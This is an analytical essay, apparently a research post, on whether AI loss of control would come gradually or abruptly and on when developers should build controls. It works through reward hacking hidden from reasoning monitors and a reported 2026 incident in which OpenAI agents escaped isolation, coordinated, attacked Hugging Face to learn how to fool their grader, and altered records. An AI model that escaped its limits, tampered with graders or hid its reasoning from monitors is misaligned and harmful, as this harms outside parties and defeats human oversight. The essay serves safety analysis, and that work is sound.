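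Together, these figures show that a monitor of written reasoning could have been very misleading. If the features of the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone counting only the mentioned hacks would have seen a fall of about 10%, while the total rose by a quarter.

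Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. It also avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal, according to a passage the AI blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. That policy removes the most direct pressure on models to keep misbehaviour out of their reasoning, but other pressures can have the same effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which used open models to repeat MacDiarmid and colleagues' work, describes one such pressure, a common RL technique that penalises a model for drifting too far from the way it wrote before training. With this penalty, the models learned to hack their tests while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. This may be because the penalty discouraged writing about hacking, which the original model rarely did.

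Developers may also not know how well a model could conceal its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google could not rule out that the model was near a threshold for stealth and situational awareness, at which it might evade oversight unless developers added protections. After reading the safety report, thezvi concluded that Argon's reasoning is readable by default and that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This drop in performance gives developers some protection, since the tasks on which a breach would do the most damage are often hard.

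### The signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find security weaknesses and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The incident is the best-documented case so far of AI agents getting past several of their limits outside an experiment designed to make them do so.

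The timeline below combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the longer technical report OpenAI published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a task it couldn't complete tried to reach the internet and failed | None reported |
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | None reported |
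| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed this and an agent's messages to others, but testing and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents caused an outage in a shared internal service | Staff opened a security incident, repaired the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
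| 8 July | Agents regained contact with one another and access to the internet | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the evaluations, and on 20 July it connected its own agents to the attack |

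The first note between agents came 60 days before the intrusion, the internal team's observation about six weeks before, and the June alert two weeks before. Staff saw several of these signs, so the main failure was not acting on them. The alert that stopped the evaluations came eight days after the intrusion began. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company learned of the breach about a week late, which is true of the intrusion itself.

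Staff seem to have treated each sign as a separate and fairly ordinary problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the responders to the June alert had already discovered that agents were exchanging messages through a shared service. Yet the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later did not know about the messages or understand their importance. They treated the outage as a security fault and closed the weaknesses they had found. Their repairs also wiped the agents' messages but did not change what made the agents look for ways to communicate, and the agents had set up a new one within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

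According to OpenAI, the agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic grader, and there was little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Investigators found small alterations in some of the agents' records. OpenAI had tools for monitoring written reasoning but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

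### What OpenAI found in the training records

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the research model's training records. During one training run, attempts to search for hidden files or grading code, and to test the limits of the workspace, had become more common. Some had earned a high reward, which would have reinforced them. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original into its answer and received full credit.

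By contrast, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant over the training run, while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data that the agents shouldn't have shared, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have seen no warning. For example, if serious cases rose from one to 20 in every 10,000 attempts while minor ones fell from 99 to 80, the total would stay at 100 even though serious cases had become 20 times as common.

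Another possible warning was available before the evaluations began. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of them may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. A developer who knew that hopeless tasks and large budgets encourage agents to look for other routes could have identified the risky runs without reading the agents' reasoning.

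### Gradual and abrupt readings

The incident can be read as a gradual failure. It began with a failed attempt to reach the internet and a request for a file, then escalated over two months. Each step built on earlier ones, and the training records show some of the underlying habits becoming more common. Agents with larger reasoning budgets joined in more often, which also suggests that the tendency varies by degree. On this reading, OpenAI had enough warning and didn't use it.

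The last few days support the abrupt reading. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that more than 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. About 1,200 eventually took part, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon joined it. Some agents refused, but many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task and still took part.

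Communication between agents can produce this kind of jump without any change in their skill. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past its limits. If they work alone, about one should succeed. If they share discoveries, all 1,200 can use any route that one of them finds, and there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a route. The average number past their limits therefore rises from about one to about 840. A developer who tested agents one at a time would measure the 1 in 1,000 chance correctly but greatly underestimate the damage.

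Whether the failure was gradual or abrupt therefore depends on what it is plotted against. It was gradual over the training run and fairly gradual by calendar date until July, but abrupt when plotted against the number of agents in contact with one another. It was also abrupt for OpenAI's leaders, who saw only the outage and then the alert. The incident provides almost no evidence about what happens as capability rises, because one research model caused most of it and nobody has published the same measurements for weaker and stronger models.

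The two investigations also differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, which affects how far the incident bears on the separation assumption. OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. Stealing answers exploits a badly protected test, but fooling the grader by altering the evidence it relies on is tampering. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents put a large research effort into how their own limits were enforced. They wrongly believed the grader would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not, so the extra work could not raise their scores.

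### How far the incident can be trusted as evidence

The rising curves from training come from monitors that OpenAI improved after the incident, specifically to detect the kinds of behaviour that caused it. The curves are good evidence that the behaviour became more common, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have seen it at the time, because a monitor built in April would have been designed to detect many other things as well. The claim that current monitors would have given more than a day's notice has the same weakness. The next failure may not resemble this one, and a monitor tuned to this one would probably be worse at detecting it.

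OpenAI was also running the models with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure their full abilities. In some later tests, adding the instructions and software from its products cut the rate at which a model tried to compromise systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100. A customer's run is therefore less likely to go wrong than the incident suggests. But if one run in 100 goes wrong without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction still leaves about one failure in 10,000 runs.

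Outside investigators could check only part of what happened. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records they reviewed were from 7 July or later. They could not question the research model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so no independent party has confirmed the rise during training. That rise is the strongest support for the gradual reading.

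Their findings are also somewhat uncertain. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the incident, and it made mistakes that they took some time to notice. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What tests had shown before

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 earlier studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape its developers' control, including reward hacking, strategic deception and situational awareness. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would generalise to real use.

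They describe the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a judgement of its quality and direction, not an estimate of probability. Most of the properties had some support, but no study scored highly on generalising to real use. Most of the seven assessments of strategic deception were positive, as were both assessments of reward hacking. Studies of whether models could copy themselves to other machines had conflicting results.

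Situational awareness is the property that matters most to the argument for abrupt failure, but the evidence leaned against models having it, and the best-designed study found against it. However, its rating depended more than any other property's on how strictly the researchers scored the studies. Stricter scoring moved it from "weakly implausible" to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could move it to "weakly plausible". The underlying problem is that a model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has memorised the answers. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025. A year later, the agents in the OpenAI incident were reasoning at length about how their grader worked, though they got important details wrong.

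These tests only slightly support the view that failure will be gradual. If it is gradual, fairly weak systems should show faint signs of trouble, and researchers found such signs. But the tests might show them even if failure will be abrupt, because researchers often design tests to draw out the behaviour they are looking for. Suppose artificial tests would show faint signs 90% of the time if failure is gradual and 60% if it is abrupt. If you start with even odds, seeing those signs should raise your confidence in gradual failure only to 60%. More tests of the same kind would add less evidence than the same number of independent tests, since they share the same weaknesses.

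The choice of studies further weakens the support. Uuk and colleagues picked them partly for their influence, and striking positive results tend to attract more attention than negative ones. They also assessed whether a property was present, not how it changes as models improve, so even highly rated studies would not have settled whether failure is gradual. Settling that would require measuring the same behaviour repeatedly in successively stronger models, under conditions close to real use. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run sufficiently realistic tests for the most dangerous properties.

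## When to invest in controls under each view

Developers have to decide when to build controls without knowing whether failure will be gradual or abrupt. If they expect it to be gradual, they could wait for signs of trouble and then build controls for the problems they see. This is safe only if the signs appear early enough for developers to finish the controls before the failure.

### The break-even chance of a timely warning

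Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent will get past its limits, that this would cause a loss of 1,000, and that building a control early costs 30 more than waiting for a warning. Let $w$ be the chance that a failure would come with a warning early enough to build the control. A developer who waits has an expected loss of

$$0.1 \times 1000 \times (1-w) = 100(1-w)$$

This is more than 30 when $w$ is below 70%, so in that case it is better to act early. For a failure with probability $p$ and loss $L$, and an extra cost of $C$, acting early pays when

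$$w < 1 - \frac{C}{pL}$$

A 70% chance of a useful warning is hard to reach, because a measurable change must occur, somebody must see it, and somebody must act on it. Each of these three steps would need a chance of about 89%, given that the earlier steps had happened.

The calculation assumes that a control built early works, that one built after a warning works equally well, and that false alarms do no harm. The first assumption is the most doubtful. If an early control works with probability $e$, and the developer keeps watching for warnings anyway, the break-even chance falls to $1 - 0.3/e$. For a control that works 60% of the time, the break-even chance is 50%. If $e$ is below 30%, acting early is never worthwhile.

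The break-even chance also depends on the size of the loss and the chance of failure. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even chance is 97%, and hardly anyone could justify waiting. If the loss is 1,000 but the chance of failure is only 5%, the break-even chance is 40%.

The two views of failure imply different values of $w$, the probability of a timely warning. Suppose that probability is 90% if failure is gradual and 20% if it is abrupt. Someone who gives gradual failure a probability of $g$ should then expect $w = 0.2 + 0.7g$, which exceeds 70% only if $g$ is above about 71%. With these numbers, a developer who thinks gradual failure is somewhat more likely than not should still act early.

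### How a faster pace uses up the margin

The margin after a warning is how much more capable the agent has to become before it fails. Suppose the margin is one doubling of capability, measured by the length of task an agent can complete. If capability doubles every six months, a control that takes four months to build is ready two months early. If capability doubles every three months, the same control is a month late, even though the warning was just as clear and came at the same level of capability.

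Growth in this measure of capability has sped up. METR originally estimated that task length doubled every seven months, while *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. According to the post, METR's tasks cover only coding, so the choice of tasks may explain some of the change.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gave a more direct estimate for one company. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that number had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

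At 1.9 times the old rate, a margin that used to last six months lasts 3.2. Across the interval, it lasts between 2.1 and 4.0 months, so a control that takes four months would almost certainly be late. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's wider range for the overall speed-up as about 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, the margin lasts 4.6 months, so the control would be ready in time. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, so a developer who planned on that forecast would have thought it safe to wait. These estimates hold only if an agent's skill at getting past its limits grows in step with its benchmark scores, which nobody has shown.

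AI can also speed up work on controls. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive. If AI halves the four months needed for the control, the control will again be ready in time. But part of those four months may be spent on trials of fixed length. If AI can halve only two of the four months, the control takes three months, which is nearly the whole margin. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but not enough to keep up with the fastest possible progress in capability.

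Recognising a warning also takes time. METR's investigation lasted 11 weeks, which would leave about two weeks of a three-month margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement 16 weeks after 15 July. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration of AI development.

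### Which controls can wait

Nobody knows the margin in advance, but a developer can use the model to decide which controls to build first. Suppose every failure has a visible sign and the margin is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months. If the pace doubles, the longest possible margin falls to six months.

| Lead time of the control | Chance that it is in time, at the old pace | At twice the pace |
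|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 96% | 92% |
| 2 months | 83% | 67% |
| 4 months | 67% | 33% |
| 8 months | 33% | 0% |

With a break-even chance of 70%, the developer can put off the two-month control only at the old pace, and the half-month control at either pace.

In a 2014 essay on reducing existential risks, threats to humanity's whole future, Ord weighed similar reasons for working early or late. People see a problem more clearly as it gets closer, so early work is more likely to address the wrong version of it. But a field's direction is easier to change before it has settled, and people who start by improving their skills or recruiting others can do more later. Some work also has serial depth, meaning each step needs the result of the one before, so four one-month steps take four months however many engineers a company hires.

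Ord advised concentrating on direction, skills and recruitment for a decade and leaving more of the work on specific risks until afterwards. That decade is now over. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should accept deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world and plan a range of work that reflects it. For controls, this could mean starting now on those that take a long time to develop and delaying those that can be developed quickly.

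### Promising to stop

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, proposes making it safer to wait by adopting commitments of the form "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place" (*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Development or release would be delayed if the mitigations were not ready. The aim is to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing technology unnecessarily.

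The promise to delay changes the decision model a great deal because the margin is an amount of capability. A developer who stops making the agent more capable can take as long as it needs to finish the control, so any warning before the failure comes in time, however fast capability had been growing. This works only if developers can test for X and X appears before the danger does, so it suits gradual failure. An agent that complies with its limits until it expects to succeed in breaking them might give no sign of X in time.

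It also works only if the company actually stops. *Retroactive if-then commitments* describes a commitment somebody could have written in 2020: pause development if an AI seems deceptive or misaligned, or pretends to be aligned. Models have since done these things, or come close, and companies have continued development. Nobody had made that promise, so this is evidence that standards shift, not that companies break their word. But if a company would keep such a promise only half the time, $w$ can't be above 50%, and acting early is worth it in the original example.

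### Succeeding at the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers will have to succeed on the first critical try, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Yudkowsky had made the argument earlier in *AGI Ruin*, using an example from neural networks. For decades, most networks used sigmoids, complicated functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers eventually switched to a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and works far better. Yudkowsky expects developers to make the first critical try with methods comparable to sigmoids, though he thinks people could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries.

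This is a reason not to wait, because the failure we would learn from would also be fatal. But it is also a reason to doubt early controls, since a design that has never had a real test may have a low $e$. In the decision model, if $e$ is below 30%, the control isn't worth investing in at any value of $w$. The remaining option is not to build the agent, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

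Critics expect AI to improve in smaller steps, with many survivable failures before any system could overpower humanity. Suppose an early control has a 50% chance of working, and each failure in a weaker system lets developers cut the remaining chance that it won't work by a third. After three such failures, the control has an 85% chance of working, and the break-even chance of a warning rises from 40% to 65%. Intermediate failures therefore make early investment more attractive, even though people often cite them as a reason to wait.

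In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith ties the idea of a first critical try to the first point, if there is one, at which AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. He distinguishes cases where a single AI could do this from cases that involve several. He adds that developers can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI that attempts a takeover. People sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, because they have learned enough from similar work with lower stakes.

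The disagreement is largely about whether low-stakes tests of AI are similar enough to the real case. Tests of a barrier such as a locked file may be similar enough, because developers can tell an agent to attack the barrier and see whether it holds. This doesn't work if the agent deliberately performs badly. Tests are much less informative about whether an agent will choose to comply, if its choice depends on how likely it is to succeed in getting around its limits.

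### OpenAI's response to a failure

OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face intrusion. Finance.ua's *После инцидента с Hugging Face* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the incident and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Under the new rules, checks become stricter as models become more capable, and the monitoring system should flag suspicious activity within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the rules were not a direct response to the intrusion and that the pace of AI development and the hacking skills of an upcoming model, Astra, had also influenced them.

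EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools. That was about four months after the intrusion, which gives a rough upper limit on how long such a control takes to put in place. Parts of it were already working in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

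Waiting for a failure before investing in controls makes sense under the gradual view, in which the first serious failure is survivable and resembles later ones. It is a poor policy if the first failure could be the worst. OpenAI's new monitors would have given about a day's notice in July, which is plenty of time to stop a run but far too little to build a new control. A late warning is therefore useful only to developers who already have a way to respond.

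According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The framework sets the company's thresholds for severe risks. New evidence may well justify stricter rules, but people outside a company have less reason to rely on a threshold as a promise if the company can rewrite it when it gets close.

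### Anthropic's use of a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy allows it to act before it observes a problem. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic first said in its stock-market filing that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met it, because of the progress it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

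A forecast suits the abrupt view because developers can act on it before the agent shows any sign of trouble. In this case it also avoided a measurement problem, since METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, and no one could tell from the benchmark scores alone whether observed progress had doubled. But a forecast adds lead time only if it comes before the observation would have. Cotra had already concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If that is right, the forecast gained the company little or no time.

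### A fixed wait between models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes building some of the lead time into the development schedule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued in September that companies should improve capability more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

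Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no security incident prompted the delay.

In the earlier example, the margin is three months and the control takes four, so an extra 14 days would not be enough. Six weeks would bring the margin to about 4.4 months, just enough, and 60 to 90 days would bring it to five or six. The waiting rules would probably add less, because researchers could keep using older models to develop the next one. The rules also wouldn't help if the new model could already get past its limits, since the company could use it for other work during the wait.

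A fixed delay doesn't depend on warning signs, so it suits the abrupt view, as long as developers use the time to build or test something. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders can't check the delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic would realise in time if it could no longer build AI safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. It also reports that the US congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which makes sense for someone who trusts neither warnings nor early controls.

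### Limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki had suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next token of text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower perplexity is better. He proposed that companies agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

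Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models fell. The loss was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and 0.91 with GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

A limit on loss suits the abrupt view because it can stop development while the agent still behaves well. The limit is hard to set, though, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. It may come too late or hold back a harmless model. Pachocki adds that loss has an unknown minimum, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. Even steady progress in ability would then look increasingly abrupt when plotted against loss.

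Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out everything a model learns from RL, as Pachocki had acknowledged. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

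| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have missed the growth in o3's reasoning about its grader, which happened entirely during RL.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more RL, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to gain time before an abrupt failure could therefore make failure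 more likely.

Kaplan would track measures besides loss, such as capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Of these, the ability to evade monitoring is the most closely related to the separation assumption. It is also the hardest to measure accurately, because a model might deliberately do badly on the test.

### What is worth doing on either view

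In the decision model, early action is worth up to 10 if failure is gradual and warnings are timely in 90% of cases, and up to 80 if failure is abrupt and warnings are timely in 20% of cases. A measure that costs less than 10 is therefore worth taking on either view, and one that costs more than 80 is not worth taking on either. The choice between the two views affects the decision only for measures that cost between 10 and 80.

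Fixing ordinary security weaknesses is a good candidate for the first group. It makes the systems that enforce an agent's limits harder for the agent to reach, however well it understands its situation, and it keeps out human intruders too. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. Deciding in advance who can stop a run, and on what evidence, takes little effort and speeds up the response to any warning. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky makes a similar case for cheap, practical measures that other companies might copy.

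Monitoring costs more, but a developer who plans to wait needs it, because a 90% chance of a timely warning assumes that somebody is watching. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its agents. With over 21,000 blocked decisions, a doubling of the rate would stand out, whereas a test of 100 runs would probably show nothing. If failure is abrupt, the same monitors can still prompt someone to stop a run within minutes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues for giving top priority to safeguards of this general kind, which let developers catch and correct a misaligned model even if they can't reliably prevent one.

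Developers can also build part of a control in advance. Suppose that spending 8 on design and testing cuts the work left after a warning from four months to one. If the margin is equally likely to be anything up to six months, a developer who waits has an expected loss of 67. One who prepares has a total expected cost of about 25, compared with 30 for building the whole control early. This comparison assumes that every failure has a visible sign. If more than about 6% of failures came with no sign, building the whole control early would be better.

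Investing in controls too early has drawbacks. OpenAI expects its monitoring to use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, so a company with a fixed number of chips could run about 17% fewer agents if it monitored them all. By comparison, Anthropic used 6% of its research computing for safety in one week of July 2026. An early control may also be designed for a failure that never happens, as Ord's point about nearsightedness suggests. And if a control delays useful AI, people wait longer for its benefits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers how that delay affects people alive today, but sets aside the aim of minimising existential risk.

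Competition can further increase the loss caused by acting early. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the delay gives the lead to a less careful company, whose agents have a 13% chance of failure instead of 10%. This adds 30 to the expected loss, which doubles the loss caused by acting early and lowers the break-even chance of a warning from 70% to 40%. A rule that applied to every company would prevent this extra loss, but only if the companies followed it.
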